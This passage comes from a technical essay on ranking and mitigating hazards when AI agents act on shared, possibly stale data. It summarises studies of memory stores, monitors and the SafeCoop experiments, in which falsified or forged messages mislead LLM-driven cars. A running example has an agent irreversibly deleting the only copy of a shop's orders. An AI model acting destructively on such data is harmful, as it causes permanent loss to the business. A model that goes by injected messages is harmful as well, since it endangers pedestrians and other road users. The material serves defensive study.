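Pumfrey's trials provide some evidence on whether a second method finds anything new. In the largest team trial, five people applied an early form of SHARD to an aircraft subsystem that handled testing and maintenance data. Other engineers had already examined the subsystem with functional failure analysis, in which the analyst asks what happens if a function is absent, unwanted or incorrect. In two days, the SHARD team finished examining only seven flows. For those flows, they found every safety-related failure in the earlier analysis and confirmed a suspected hazard that the earlier analysis had not described. Their results also showed more clearly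 than the earlier analysis how one failure led to another.

The trial was small, and the comparison was not independent because some of the team had worked on the earlier analysis. The participants thought that SHARD would cost substantially more, but a later trial at British Aerospace Airbus put the cost at roughly the same level. The later analysis revealed a problem that the project's developers had not found until they tested the equipment, and the analysis cost less than a twenty-fifth of the redesign that followed. Pumfrey warns that this one discovery distorts the figures. Both trials predate STPA, so they can't show what guide words would add to it.

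For the shop, a reasonable compromise is to use STPA first to find the commands that could do serious harm. The team can then apply guide words to the information used to decide on `delete_server`, the one command that nobody can undo, and draw up a failure table for the tools that are supposed to catch a mistake. This puts most of the effort into that command and leaves out the flows that lead only to a harmless report.

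## How should the hazards be ranked?

The analyses of the invented shop revealed more problems than a small team can fix at once. To decide where to start, engineers rate each hazard and sort the hazards by rating. The common rating schemes all include severity but combine it with different factors, and they can rank the same hazards in opposite orders.

### Ratings for cars

Carmakers use hazard analysis and risk assessment (HARA), which is part of ISO 26262, the international safety standard for electrical and electronic systems in road vehicles. Engineers first pair a malfunction with a driving situation. The consultancy Kugler Maag gives the example of headlights that go out on a winding country road at night. The engineers then rate three things:

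- Severity, from S0 to S3, is how badly people could be hurt.
- Exposure, from E0 to E4, is how often the driving situation arises.
- Controllability, from C0 to C3, is whether someone can still avert the injury. In automated cars, according to the trade magazine Autonomous Vehicle International, this means a driver's or passenger's ability to override the automation.

The online notes *Hazard Analysis and Risk Assessment (HARA)* give rough percentages for the controllability classes. More than 99% of drivers can avoid the accident at C1, more than 90% at C2, and fewer than 90% at C3. Engineers who are unsure whether to choose C2 or C3 should choose C3.

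A table converts the three ratings into an Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL) from A to D, with D requiring the strictest development. If no rating is zero, adding the three ratings gives the same result. A total of 10 gives D, 9 gives C, 8 gives B and 7 gives A. Lower totals need only ordinary quality management.

Because the ratings are added, a rare situation can offset a severe outcome. A possibly fatal failure in a rare situation (S3, E2, C3) and a failure that causes light injury in an everyday one (S1, E4, C3) both add up to 8, so they get the same rating, ASIL B.

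HARA ranks hazards but is little help in finding them. When the US road safety agency NHTSA studied automated lane centering, it used HARA together with HAZOP, FMEA and STPA.

### Ratings for military systems

The US Department of Defense's *System Safety* (2012), better known as MIL-STD-882E, combines severity with probability:

| Probability | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
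| Frequent | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Probable | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Occasional | High | Serious | Medium | Low |
| Remote | Serious | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Improbable | Medium | Medium | Medium | Low |

A death or a loss of at least $10 million is catastrophic. Financial losses are critical from $1 million and marginal from $100,000. By these limits, a shop's loss of $300,000 worth of orders would be marginal, even if it bankrupted the shop. A small business would have to adapt the definitions, which organisations may do with formal approval.

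Software gets a separate scheme, because engineers can't estimate how often a program will fail in the way they can for a pump. They rate how much control the software has instead of how likely it is to fail. Tran, Tran and Tran (2022), in *Assessing the Software Control Autonomy of System Functions in Safety-Critical Systems*, describe this as unique to the standard. Here are its five categories, applied to the shop:

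| Category | Degree of control | Example in the shop |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Autonomous | Nothing can reliably step in before the harm | The agent deletes servers at once |
| 2. Semi-autonomous | Independent safeguards have time to step in | Each deletion waits an hour while a separate program checks traffic |
| 3. Redundant, fault tolerant | Someone else must complete the command, and several independent safeguards exist | A person approves each deletion, with a traffic check and a tested backup |
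| 4. Influential | The software only informs decisions | The agent suggests servers to review |
| 5. No safety impact | The software neither controls nor informs anything relevant to safety | The agent drafts the staff newsletter |

Category and severity together give an index from 1 to 5, which sets how much checking the software needs. The Department of Defense notes that the index "is not an assessment of risk". At index 1, developers must analyse the requirements, architecture, design and code, and do in-depth safety testing. If they skip this work, they must record the software's contribution to risk as high. At index 4, they only need to do safety testing.

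This approach suits agents because nobody has years of failure data for a new model. But according to slides from a 2023 talk, published by the defence industry association NDIA, the standard had no guidance on AI and was under revision. GlobalSpec's *Standard Practice System Safety* (2023) lists an updated edition from September of that year.

Other NDIA slides say that when engineers calculate how failures combine, they typically set a program's probability of failure to 1 if they have no evidence that it is reliable. This is hardly pessimistic for an agent that has only one wrong row to go on, because Hu and Ramachandran's models readily followed a single outdated note.

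### Multiplying ranks

In an FMEA, analysts often rate severity, occurrence and detection from 1 to 10 and multiply the ratings to get the risk priority number. A high detection rating means existing checks would probably miss the problem.

Two hazards can get the same score even when their expected losses differ widely. Suppose that losing the shop's orders scores 10 × 2 × 5 = 100, and a slow checkout page scores 4 × 5 × 5 = 100, so they rank as equally urgent. Suppose also that severity 10 means a loss of $5 million and severity 4 a loss of $5,000, while occurrence 2 means once in ten years and occurrence 5 means four times a year. The expected annual loss is then $500,000 for the orders, 25 times the $20,000 for the checkout page.

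Multiplying the ranks wrongly treats them as amounts. A hazard with an occurrence rank of 4 happens more often than one with a rank of 2, but not necessarily twice as often. Multiplying also produces many ties, because the 1,000 possible combinations of ranks give only 120 different scores.

The product also rewards the wrong kind of improvement. If a slightly better check lowers the detection rank for the lost orders from 5 to 4, the score falls from 100 to 80. A team that works only on hazards that score 100 or more could then drop this one, although the loss would be just as bad and permanent.

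### The case against risk matrices

Tables such as the military one, known as risk matrices, avoid multiplication but have related problems. In *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, Cox (2008) showed mathematically that a typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction (for example, less than 10%) of randomly chosen pairs of hazards. It can give very different risks the same grade, and can grade the smaller of two risks higher. When frequent hazards tend to be mild and rare ones severe, a matrix can do worse than a random ordering.

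For example, suppose a matrix rates a hazard "high" if its yearly probability is above 50% and its loss is above $500,000, "medium" if only one of these is true, and "low" if neither is.

| Hazard | Yearly probability | Loss | Expected yearly loss | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 65% | $100,000 | $65,000 | Medium |
| Y | 40% | $350,000 | $140,000 | Low |
| Z | 10% | $650,000 | $65,000 | Medium |

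Hazard Y has the largest expected loss but the lowest grade. An agent's hazards may well follow this pattern, because its daily commands, such as restarts, are usually milder than the ones it gives a few times a year.

Cox also points out that users have to interpret the categories, so two people may grade the same risk in opposite ways. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021) supports this critique but also describes the appeal of matrices, which are simple and which people praise most when there is little or no data.

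Practitioners defend risk matrices on fairly modest grounds. Julian Talbot (2018) accepts their many limitations but finds them very effective for getting timely results in a workshop. In a reply to Cox, Talbot objects that the only consequence table in Cox's paper is a poor example of how to define consequences. Wolters Kluwer, which publishes guidance on risk matrices, concedes that a matrix alone is a poor tool for making decisions. It considers matrices best suited to ranking events, since they can separate really bad events from less bad ones.

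This defence works for broad groups. If one hazard could ruin the shop and another would annoy a few customers, a matrix will usually separate them, and the team can start work the same afternoon. The defence fails for finer ordering because, as hazard Y shows, the ranking can be wrong. The shop lacks the data for a proper calculation, so a matrix is a reasonable way to order the work as long as the severity stays visible next to the grade. It would be a bad way to divide a budget or decide whether an agent is safe enough.

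### Three server hazards under two schemes

The table below uses invented scores to compare the risk priority number with the military scheme for software. The agent acts without approval or delay, so it belongs in control category 1. The shop defines its own severity categories and counts permanent loss of the orders as catastrophic.

| Hazard | Severity × occurrence × detection | Place by product | Severity category | Index |
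|---|---|---|---|---|
| The orders are gone because the agent deleted the only copy | 10 × 2 × 7 = 140 | 2nd | Catastrophic | 1 |
| A server that customers need is gone because the agent deleted it | 7 × 4 × 4 = 112 | 3rd | Critical | 1 |
| A working server is down for two minutes because the agent restarted it | 3 × 9 × 6 = 162 | 1st | Marginal | 3 |

The needless restart moves from first place to last. Its product is high only because it happens often and looks like a normal restart, and two-minute interruptions would not destroy the shop's order records, however many there were. The military scheme therefore gives a better ranking for a team deciding what to fix first.

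That scheme has weaknesses too. It can't separate the two deletions, because category 1 gives both of them index 1. If every command had to wait for an independent check, the agent would move to category 2 and the three hazards would get indices 1, 2 and 3. The scheme also ignores frequency, so a restart every ten minutes would get the same index as one every year. The shop could therefore sort by severity first and use frequency only to order the hazards within each group.

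### What the ratings mean for an agent

Severity in HARA means physical injury, so none of the shop's hazards would rate above S0. For an agent, it is more useful to rank hazards by how many people or systems an action affects and whether anyone can undo it. The Department of Defense already considers reversibility when it rates environmental harm, classing significant damage as catastrophic if it is irreversible and critical if it is reversible. An agent can't take back a wrong price once it has sent the message, and the mistake is small if it reaches one customer but serious if it reaches 50,000.

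In *Trustworthy Agentic AI*, Syed, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) judge severity by the scope of the harm, its reversibility, the agent's autonomy and the chance of detecting the failure in time. They rate twelve example failures and call the ratings "author-assigned illustrative assessments". They give the lower of the two grades in their list to an agent that deletes active files because their names contain "old", and the higher to one that sends spam to get more email replies. A company without backups would probably consider the deletion more severe.

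Exposure also needs a new meaning. A car meets a dark country road on some nights, but a single wrong row can feed thousands of calls. Suppose that 3,000 calls use the row before anyone corrects it, and each has a 0.1% chance of ending in a harmful command. If the calls go wrong independently, the chance of at least one harmful command is

1 − 0.999^3000 ≈ 95%.

The calls are unlikely to be independent, because the same model reading the same row tends to make the same mistake. The expected number of harmful commands is still three, but they may arrive together, so the shop could see no trouble for months and then lose several servers in a few minutes. An analyst should therefore record how many decisions use a row and how quickly they follow one another.

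The military definitions of probability have separate wording for a single item and for a whole fleet. The fleet wording is the right one for a widely read record. A "remote" event is unlikely during the life of one item, but across a fleet it "can reasonably be expected to occur".

Controllability assumes that someone is at the wheel. Usually nobody watches an agent in real time, so the analyst can compare times instead. A harmful action is controllable only if

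time to notice + time to respond < time until the harm is done.

For an immediate deletion, the right-hand side may be one second. But a long delay doesn't help by itself. Google held its mistaken quota cut for weeks, but nobody received a notice, so the delay ended before anyone noticed the mistake. In the case of the Chinese ship, officials had barely enough time.

Having a person approve each command makes it more controllable only if that person can see something the agent didn't. A manager who checks a deletion against the same wrong row the agent used will approve it. This is presumably why category 3 of the military scheme requires independent safeguards as well as a person to complete the command.

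Analysts should also avoid counting the same protection twice. A tested backup makes a deletion less severe because staff can restore the data. An alert makes the deletion more controllable because someone can stop it. If analysts count the backup in both the severity and controllability ratings, the hazard will look milder than it is.

### Ranking a fact by its worst use

The schemes above rank events, but the people who maintain a shared table need to know which entries deserve the most care. Since only actions do harm, an entry's rank should come from the actions that depend on it:

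severity of an error in a fact = highest severity among the actions that depend on the fact.

| Fact | Ordinary use | Worst use | Severity |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Server 7 is retired" | Counting servers | Deleting the only copy of the orders | Catastrophic |
| "The backup finished at 2:00" | Weekly report | Deleting the original after a failed backup | Catastrophic |
| "Server 7 is healthy" | Weekly report | Leaving a frozen server down | Critical |
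| "Server 7 cost $4,000" | Accounts | A wrong total in the accounts | Negligible |

Ranking facts by their ordinary use would rank the first three almost equally. It would also miss errors that stay hidden until a later request depends on them, as in Wan and colleagues' experiments. The list of dependent actions should include actions by agents that read only a summary or copy of the entry.

A fact's rank can change even when nobody has edited the fact. While only people read the status table, they use its entries to make decisions and can question them. Once an agent with `delete_server` reads the table, a typing error can lead the agent to delete a server. The shop should therefore review its ranking whenever the table changes, an agent gets a new tool, or a new agent is allowed to read the table.

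Any text in the prompt can influence any command, so in the worst case every fact the agent reads would inherit the severity of the agent's most dangerous tool, and the ranking would distinguish nothing. In practice, a team could start with the facts that the agent is supposed to check before each severe command, then falsify the others one at a time in a test copy of the shop and see whether the agent's commands change. If a wrong purchase price never leads to a deletion over many runs, it is reasonable to rank that price lower, at least until the shop switches to another model.

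### Rating failures in a running system

A team can also rank failures after they happen, to decide which ones a person should look at. Boston, Hanson and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring Agentic Systems Before They're Reliable*, adapted the four military severity categories for this purpose:

| Level | Meaning | Response |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | The failure undermines the whole process | Stop automated processing and call in a person immediately |
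| L2 | Results are materially wrong, or the system misses something significant | A person reviews the results before anyone relies on them |
| L3 | Results are worse but usable | Staff check samples from time to time |
| L4 | There is hardly any effect | Software handles the failure or defers it |

The full method also rates probability (how likely a failure is to occur or recur) and exposure (how many components it affects and for how long). The experiment used severity alone because a single test system couldn't provide realistic values for the other two.

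Boston and colleagues generated sets of ten audit documents for 120 fictional companies. For 100 of the companies, they also made a version with one planted error, such as a wrong total, which gave 220 runs. The agent system found none of the planted errors. It had two known faults. It read every document as an invoice, and the step that should have compared documents received nothing to compare.

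Eight monitoring rules then flagged 10,453 problems in the system's logs. The method sent the 10,210 problems at L3 to automatic tracking and the 243 at L2 to people, which cut the number of cases people had to review by a factor of 43. However, only 23 of those 243 cases came from the system's own behaviour. The other 220 were the same false alarm, in which the test software had counted hidden Mac files as documents.

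The ranking did reduce human review, but the experiment doesn't show that people reviewed the right cases. Each monitoring rule had a fixed severity level, and the published counts match those levels exactly, so the details of an individual problem didn't affect its rank. One rule, which detected when the system misread documents as invoices, produced 10,057 reports, nearly all of the total. All of these were ranked L3 and got no human review. But a system that misreads its documents can't be expected to find errors in them, and the definition of L2 includes missing significant findings.

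Each misread field was a small problem, but thousands of them showed that the system couldn't do its job. A team ranking failures should therefore group them by cause, then rate each cause. In the shop, a hundred wrong answers from one outdated row should count as one widespread problem.

### Letting a model rate severity

Rating thousands of failures by hand is slow, so some researchers give the task to a language model. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, tested agents built on 15 models. In the part on safety, GPT-4o read the record of each run and scored every error from 0 to 10. The researchers then converted the scores into weights:

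| GPT-4o's score | Label in GPT-4o's instructions | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5–3 | Low | 0.25 |
| 3.5–5.5 | Medium | 0.25 |
| 6–8 | High | 0.5 |
| 8.5–10 | Critical | 1 |

An exposure of personal data, which the instructions rate "high", therefore counts half as much as a destructive deletion, which in turn counts only four times as much as a simple wrong output. These ratios strongly affect the results, but the paper gives no evidence for them.

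The safety score is

1 − (share of tasks with a violation × average weight of those violations),

where a task with several violations counts only its worst one. An agent that commits a low-severity violation in 10% of tasks scores 1 − 0.1 × 0.25 = 0.975. An agent that does something critical in 2.5% of tasks scores 1 − 0.025 × 1 = 0.975 as well. This is the same problem as with the risk priority number, but Rabanser and colleagues reduce it by also reporting the two parts separately. They keep safety out of their overall reliability score, because an average could hide an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe in the remaining 1%.

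Rabanser and colleagues found that, in simulated customer service for an airline, the newest models broke the rules much less often than older ones. Wrong charges or refunds were the most common violation. GPT-4o rated most violations as low to moderate in severity, but the paper reports no comparison with human ratings. Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that a model's judgement has its own reliability problems, and they leave human validation to future work.

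Such a comparison would be especially important for failures caused by bad information, because the model that rates the run is given much the same record as the agent was. Suppose the shop's agent deletes the only copy of the orders. The record contains a manager's request for a clean-up, a row marked "retired", a status check that returned "idle" and a successful deletion. GPT-4o is instructed to consider whether someone requested the action, as someone did here. It could easily rate the run as harmless, since the record doesn't show that any orders were lost. To rate the failure correctly, the shop would need evidence from outside the run, such as a daily count of its order records.

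## What can be done to the information before the agent uses it?

Once a team has ranked its entries by the most harmful way each could be used, it knows which to protect first. It can limit how old an entry may be, control who can overwrite it, record where it came from, and compare it with other evidence. These protections address different faults. An age limit, for example, helps against stale entries but does not stop an agent from using a new entry that is false.

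### How old is too old

A freshness limit is the greatest age at which an agent may use an entry without a new check. It depends on how often the fact changes. If a fact changes at an average rate r, and a change is equally likely at every moment, the chance that it has changed by age a is

1 − e^(−ra).

Suppose that a server's status changes once in 30 days on average, so r is 1/30 per day. The chance that a three-day-old row has gone out of date is 1 − e^(−0.1), or about 9.5%. To find the limit for a tolerated chance p, the shop solves for the age:

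a = −ln(1 − p) / r.

| Tolerated chance of a change | Freshness limit |
|---|---|
| 10% | 3.2 days |
| 1% | 7.2 hours |
| 0.1% | 43 minutes |

When the tolerated chance of a stale fact is small, the age limit shrinks in proportion to it. The shop can therefore use a long limit for counting servers and a short one for deleting them. It has to measure age from the last time the fact was checked, not the last time somebody saved the row.

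The formula assumes a constant rate, which is wrong in several common situations. If staff always move customers on Monday at 9:00, a row from 8:55 on Monday is out of date within minutes, while one from Tuesday may stay correct all week. During an outage, staff may switch the same server on and off several times in an hour. A fact can also change and change back, in which case the formula overstates the chance that the row is wrong now.

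An average over several servers can also mislead, so servers that change at different rates need different limits. If nine servers never change and a tenth changes every three days, the average is still one change per server in 30 days, but a seven-hour limit leaves a chance of nearly 10% that the tenth server's row is out of date.

### Checking the version before writing

A version check stops a writer from replacing information that has changed since the writer read it. Each row has a version number that the software raises with every change. To edit the row, an agent must send back the number it read, and the software accepts the edit only if that number is still current.

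Suppose the clean-up agent reads version 12 of the row for server 7, which lists the server as retired. Staff then change the row to "in use", which makes it version 13. When the agent tries to write "retired, ready for deletion" with version number 12, the software rejects the edit and the agent has to read the row again. The software must compare the version numbers and make the edit in one step, or another writer could change the row in between.

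The check detects only changes to the record. If staff return server 7 to service but nobody updates the row, the number stays at 12 and the software accepts the agent's edit.

Some systems compare dates instead of version numbers. *StaleBench* (Murshed, 2026) measured how well this works. It adds statements about real people and organisations to a memory store, such as which team a cyclist rides for, and then queries the store for the current value. Its test set has 468 facts that changed between 2010 and 2020. When each new statement replaced the old one, the search returned the current value first for 97.2% of facts.

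Murshed then made some statements arrive in the wrong order, as happens when an old report comes in late. With half of the facts out of order, the figure for simple replacement fell to 48.6%. A rule that replaced a statement only with one of a later date kept the figure at 97.2%. But when Murshed scrambled the dates instead, that rule scored 48.8%, and simple replacement was unaffected. The shop has to decide whether to trust its dates or its order of delivery, because no rule in the test worked when both were unreliable.

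### What it costs to remove old versions

Without any protection, the search returned an outdated statement first for 53.0% of facts, because the old and new statements name the same person and match the question about equally well. A simple fix is to take the two best matches and put the newer one first. This raised the share of facts for which the current statement came first from 46.4% to 92.5%, but the share was only 53.3% for facts with three or more versions.

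The simpler fix also left the old statement among the results. Murshed gave the top five results, without dates, to two language models and asked them the same questions. After the fix, Qwen2.5-14B's accuracy fell from 55.8% to 32.9%, while GLM-4.6's rose only from 61.1% to 67.7%. Both models scored over 97% when the store replaced the old statements instead.

A closer comparison supports the idea that the leftover statements caused the errors. Two versions of the store returned the same first result for every question and differed only in whether older versions of statements filled the remaining places. Qwen2.5 answered 98.3% of questions correctly without the older versions and 32.7% with them. Showing the year of each statement closed the gap completely, which agrees with Hu and Ramachandran's finding that correct dates help. If the shop can trust its dates, showing them takes almost no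 extra effort.

Removing old versions is harder, because the software must work out that two statements concern the same fact. In the main test, every statement gave the subject's full name. Murshed then used short forms in later statements, such as "Ebrard" for "Marcelo Ebrard". The table shows how often the current value came first:

| How the software matched statements | Full names | Short forms |
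|---|---|---|
| Exact match with a list of names | 97.2% | 16.9% |
| Similar wording | 85.9% | 51.3% |
| Approximate match with the list | 96.8% | 71.4% |
| List that includes the short forms | 97.2% | 77.6% |
| The same list, also applied to the question | 99.4% | 91.2% |

The method in the last row is the same as the one above it, except that it uses the list to interpret the question as well as the statements. This added nearly 14 points without any extra model calls. The shop can avoid most of the difficulty by giving each server a permanent identification number and rejecting any row without one. Otherwise "server 7", "s7" and "the old checkout machine" may be stored as three separate facts.

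Wrong matches are more dangerous than missed ones, because they cause the store to overwrite a true statement about something else. The store can avoid this loss by marking old entries as invalid instead of deleting them. In Murshed's test, this took about twice the storage (995 entries instead of 467) and did not reduce accuracy as long as the matching was good.

Marking old entries as invalid works only if the search uses the marks. In a test with 179 replacements, Graphiti, an open-source memory system, marked 157 old entries as invalid. Its default search ignored the marks and returned the current value first for only 34.7% of 150 facts. Putting the valid entries first raised this to 83.3%. A team that buys such a system should test what the search returns as well as whether the system detects changes.

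### Recording where a fact came from

A provenance record gives the origin of a piece of information. For the row on server 7, it could contain the following:

| Field | Example |
|---|---|
| Writer | Clean-up agent |
| Time of the observation | Monday, 9:00 |
| Method | Guess, because no recent notes existed |
| Sources | Rows 31 and 44 |

The recorded method shows whether an entry is an observation or a guess. The recorded sources let staff find every entry that depends on a faulty one, and see when two entries that seem to confirm each other come from the same place. Such a record might have exposed the chatbot's role in the report on the Chinese ship.

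Provenance can also be wrong. Murshed attached an identifier to each statement before passing it to Mem0, another memory system. One version of Mem0 sometimes gave an entry the new statement's identifier but kept the old text. The current value came first for 91.3% of facts when judged by the identifiers, but for only 57.3% when judged by the text. In a later version, 62% of the entries that the search returned had an identifier for a different person or organisation from the one in the text. The cause is unknown and may lie in the test's record-keeping, but anyone who relied on the identifiers would have been misled.

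A model can add information that has no source. When the memory system LangMem used GLM-4.6 as its model, it turned single statements into career histories. The supplied facts ended in 2020, but about a quarter of the top results mentioned later years. GLM-4.6 had evidently drawn on its training. Some of these additions were true, but nobody could have traced them to a statement in the store. Ordinary software should therefore fill in the provenance fields wherever it can, and staff should regularly compare a sample of entries with their sources.

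### Fixed rules or a model's judgement

When two entries conflict, a fixed rule can determine which one to use. For example, a live check could outrank a staff report, and a staff report could outrank a guess. If two entries rank equally, the most recently checked one could be used. Such a rule gives the same result every time, and an engineer can test it in advance. But it only works on structured fields, not on free text such as "server 1 retired, server 7 takes over".

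A language model can interpret that row, but it is slower and makes mistakes. Murshed asked GLM-4.6 to decide whether each new statement concerned a fact already in the store, which took 994 calls for 995 statements. With full names, the current value came first for 84.6% of facts using the model and 97.2% using the exact name list, which needed no calls. With short forms, the model did better than the exact list but much worse than the list that included the short forms. The comparison favours the lists, because the model did not receive one. Most of the model's errors were missed matches, which leave an old entry in place but don't destroy any information.

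Letting a model edit the store carries more risk. In a method called ERASE, a model reviews the five stored entries closest to each new statement and keeps, rewrites or deletes them. Murshed rebuilt it and tested it on 150 facts. With GLM-4.6, the search ranked the current value first for 95.3% of the facts. With the smaller Qwen2.5, it did so for 85.3%. For another 13.3%, it found no version of the fact, because Qwen2.5 had also deleted facts about people whom the new statement didn't mention. A safer design would let the model propose deletions and use a fixed rule to block any that concern a different server from the one in the new statement.

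A system called StateMem divides the work in a similar way. *Can Agent Memory Systems Track Evolving State?* describes how it works:

1. After each message, a model extracts the facts, rules and decisions, and records which of them depend on which others.
2. The model also marks any entry that the message replaces. The entry stays in the store for later inspection, but the answering model no longer sees it.
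3. An ordinary program follows the recorded links and flags the entries that depend on the changed one as possibly out of date. This step uses no model.

In the shop, the note "server 7 needs no backup" may depend on "server 7 is retired". If staff put server 7 back into service, the program would flag the backup note, whether or not anyone had mentioned backups.

The researchers tested StateMem on 322 questions about conversations in which facts changed. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash, it answered 36.3% correctly, compared with 20.5% for the best alternative and 14.9% for a model that read the whole conversation. Marking replaced entries accounted for much of the gain. Removing the dependency step raised accuracy slightly, to 37.3%. The step helped with the kinds of change it was meant for, but in long conversations it also cast doubt on facts that were still valid. The researchers wrote the test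 around the kinds of error StateMem is meant to prevent, and they treat its lead as an upper bound.

They also had the model that answers the question write out the history of each relevant value and then apply fixed rules, such as "later replaces earlier" and "recalculate a total instead of quoting it". Adding this step to six existing memory and search systems raised accuracy on their benchmark by 32 to 67 points. Of those points, 15 to 32 came from the histories and rules themselves, as measured against a control prompt of the same length and cost that had neither.

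### Cars that share what they see

These experiments measured answers to questions. Gao, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *SafeCoop*, measured what bad information does to actions. They ran 32 traffic scenarios in a driving simulator, each with four cars that used GPT-4.1-mini to drive. The cars sent one another descriptions of what they saw and intended to do, along with their position and speed. The researchers interfered with the messages in four ways:

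- They dropped some messages, or parts of them.
- They delayed messages, or sent old ones alongside current ones.
- They falsified the content, for example by inventing an emergency or moving every object in a description by 50 metres.
- They added forged senders, which repeated the false content under other names.

The driving score multiplies the share of the route that a car completes by a penalty factor for its mistakes. A collision with a pedestrian halves the score, and one with another vehicle multiplies it by 0.6. The last three columns give collisions per kilometre:

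| Condition | Driving score | Route completed | Pedestrians | Vehicles | Fixed objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest sharing | 55.94 | 72.07% | 0.37 | 0.51 | 0.15 |
| No sharing | 34.72 | 55.71% | 0.65 | 1.04 | 0.75 |
| Lost messages | 39.60 | 58.02% | 0.88 | 1.49 | 0.48 |
| Delayed messages | 42.30 | 58.08% | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.54 |
| Falsified messages | 30.31 | 42.63% | 0.45 | 0.55 | 0.41 |
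| Falsified, with forged senders | 35.13 | 49.32% | 0.54 | 0.72 | 0.10 |

The cars scored lower with falsified messages (30.31) than with no messages (34.72) because they completed much less of their routes, although all three collision rates were also lower than without sharing.

Lost messages had the opposite effect. The score was better than without sharing, but the cars hit more pedestrians and more vehicles. Total collisions rose from 2.44 to 2.85 per kilometre. One possible reason is that a car with partial information treats a missing warning as a sign that the road is clear, but the experiment did not test this. Pedestrian collisions would matter more than the overall score to a team that ranks hazards by severity.

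Small differences in the score call for caution, because meaningless text also raised it. When Gao and colleagues replaced the messages with 4,096 meaningless characters, the cars scored 40.02, slightly more than when messages were lost. The researchers suspect that longer input lets the model do more computation before it acts. This may also explain why forging the senders raised the score, when they had expected it to make the attack more harmful.

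Bad shared data can be worse than none, even in systems without language models. Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *When Autonomous Vehicle Meets V2X Cooperative Perception*, simulated cars that combined their own sensor data with data from roadside units. The best system's driving score fell from 81.0 to 65.1 when the shared data arrived half a second to a second late, which was lower than the 69.1 scored by a car that relied on its own sensors. For information about moving traffic, a freshness limit of one second can be too long.

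### Three defences for the cars

Gao and colleagues gave each car three defences, all run by GPT-4.1. The first screens a message for dangerous claims or instructions, such as advice to ignore pedestrians. The second converts the sender's description to the receiving car's viewpoint and compares it with that car's camera image. The third checks whether the message agrees with the other senders' messages, the car's own observations, and what the same sender reported a moment earlier.

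Each defence rates the sender from 1 to 5, where 5 is the most suspicious. If the average rating exceeds 2.5, the car ignores the sender.

| Attack | Score without defence | Content screening | Plus own camera | Plus agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delayed messages | 42.30 | 41.00 | 45.19 | 46.26 |
| Falsified, with forged senders | 35.13 | 49.29 | 51.78 | 52.62 |

Against falsified messages without forged senders, the full defence raised the score from 30.31 to 51.27, recovering about four fifths of the points lost to the attack. It helped less against delayed messages, which pass screening because their content was once true. A stale row in the shop's table would pass the same kind of screening, because the word "retired" does not look suspicious.

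Averaging the ratings weakens the protection. If content screening gives a message the worst rating of 5 and the other two defences each give it a 1, the average is 2.33 and the car accepts it. For severe hazards, it may be better to let any one defence block the information until someone has looked into it.

The defence was also slow. With GPT-4.1 it took 0.98 seconds, in which a car at 50 km/h travels almost 14 metres. The simulator waited for the models to finish, so the scores don't reflect this delay. Gemini 2.5 Flash was faster, at 0.74 seconds, and better at identifying bad senders, but it still exceeded the researchers' limit of half a second. GPT-4.1-mini was about as fast as Gemini but identified very few bad senders. These models are all at least a year old, and newer ones may well do better at both driving and detection.

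### When agreement misleads

Agreement between sources is strong evidence only if their errors are independent. If three independent sources are each wrong 10% of the time, all three will be wrong about 0.1% of the time. If two of them copied the third, all three will be wrong 10% of the time.

An attacker can exploit the same weakness by inventing additional cars. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that this can defeat comparison with the majority, so they also compare each message with the receiving car's own observations. Each car can hear from only three real ones, so a few forgeries can form a majority. In a shared table, a single faulty agent could create a false majority by accident if it wrote its guess into several rows under different session names.

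Similar models are harder to deal with because nobody has copied anything or forged a name. They share blind spots, so adding another such agent makes the team more confident without giving it more evidence.

The shop should therefore count separate observations rather than messages. Five rows that trace back to one staff report count as one observation, and a traffic reading counts as a second. The shop can do this with provenance records, as long as the software verifies who wrote each row.

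### The cost of discarding true information

A strict filter also removes true information. Suppose 10 of 1,000 rows are false, and the filter catches nine of them but rejects 5% of the true rows. It discards about 59 rows, of which about 50 are true.

*SafeCoop* shows that true messages can be valuable, since honest sharing raised the score by 21 points over no sharing. Gao and colleagues report no test of the defence with honest messages only, so the experiment doesn't show how many of those points would be lost by using the defence in ordinary traffic. A team should run that test before installing such a filter.

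The scores allow a rough estimate of when ignoring everyone would pay off. Honest messages gained 21.22 points, while falsified ones lost 4.41. A car that had to accept all messages or none would score better by accepting them unless the chance of falsification was above

21.22 / (21.22 + 4.41) ≈ 83%.

This is a poor rule for safety, because the score counts a collision with a pedestrian as a loss of points. But it shows that discarding information whenever it is in doubt has a downside.

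The harm from ignoring true information depends on what the information would lead the agent to do. If the shop ignores a true row that lists server 7 as retired, it pays for an idle machine a little longer, but if it ignores a true note that server 7 holds the only copy of the orders, it may lose them permanently. ReGround's deletion rule doesn't distinguish between these cases. A better rule would require strong evidence before accepting information that permits a dangerous command, and equally strong evidence before discarding information that warns against one.

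Agents shouldn't trust every warning unconditionally, because a false warning also does damage. An invented emergency can stop a car, and a mistaken "do not restart" warning can keep customers out of a shop. An unconfirmed warning should therefore trigger a prompt check, with a named person to resolve it and a time limit.

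## What can limit the action when the information is still wrong?

Some wrong entries will get past every filter and freshness limit, so the shop also needs protections between the agent's decision and its effect. Each is a mitigation layer, which can stop or soften a loss when the others fail. The table lists six, roughly from strongest to weakest:

| Protection | In the shop | When it fails |
|---|---|---|
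| Remove the tool | The agent can only suggest deletions | The agent has another way to delete, or a person follows a wrong suggestion |
| Make the action reversible | The tool switches the server off and keeps its disk for 30 days | Nobody notices the mistake within 30 days |
| Check the live state | The tool measures traffic just before it deletes | The server is idle but holds the only copy of the orders |
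| Restrict the data | A row based on a guess can't lead to a deletion | A row that staff wrote is out of date |
| Ask a person | The manager approves each deletion | The manager sees the same wrong row as the agent |
| Monitor and recover | A program counts the order records every hour, and staff restore missing ones | The backup is empty |

Removing the tool comes first because it works even if the table, the agent and the manager are all wrong. The order is a rule of thumb, though. If the danger is that a frozen server stays down, taking `restart_server` away from the agent makes that more likely.

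### Removing the tool or making its effect reversible

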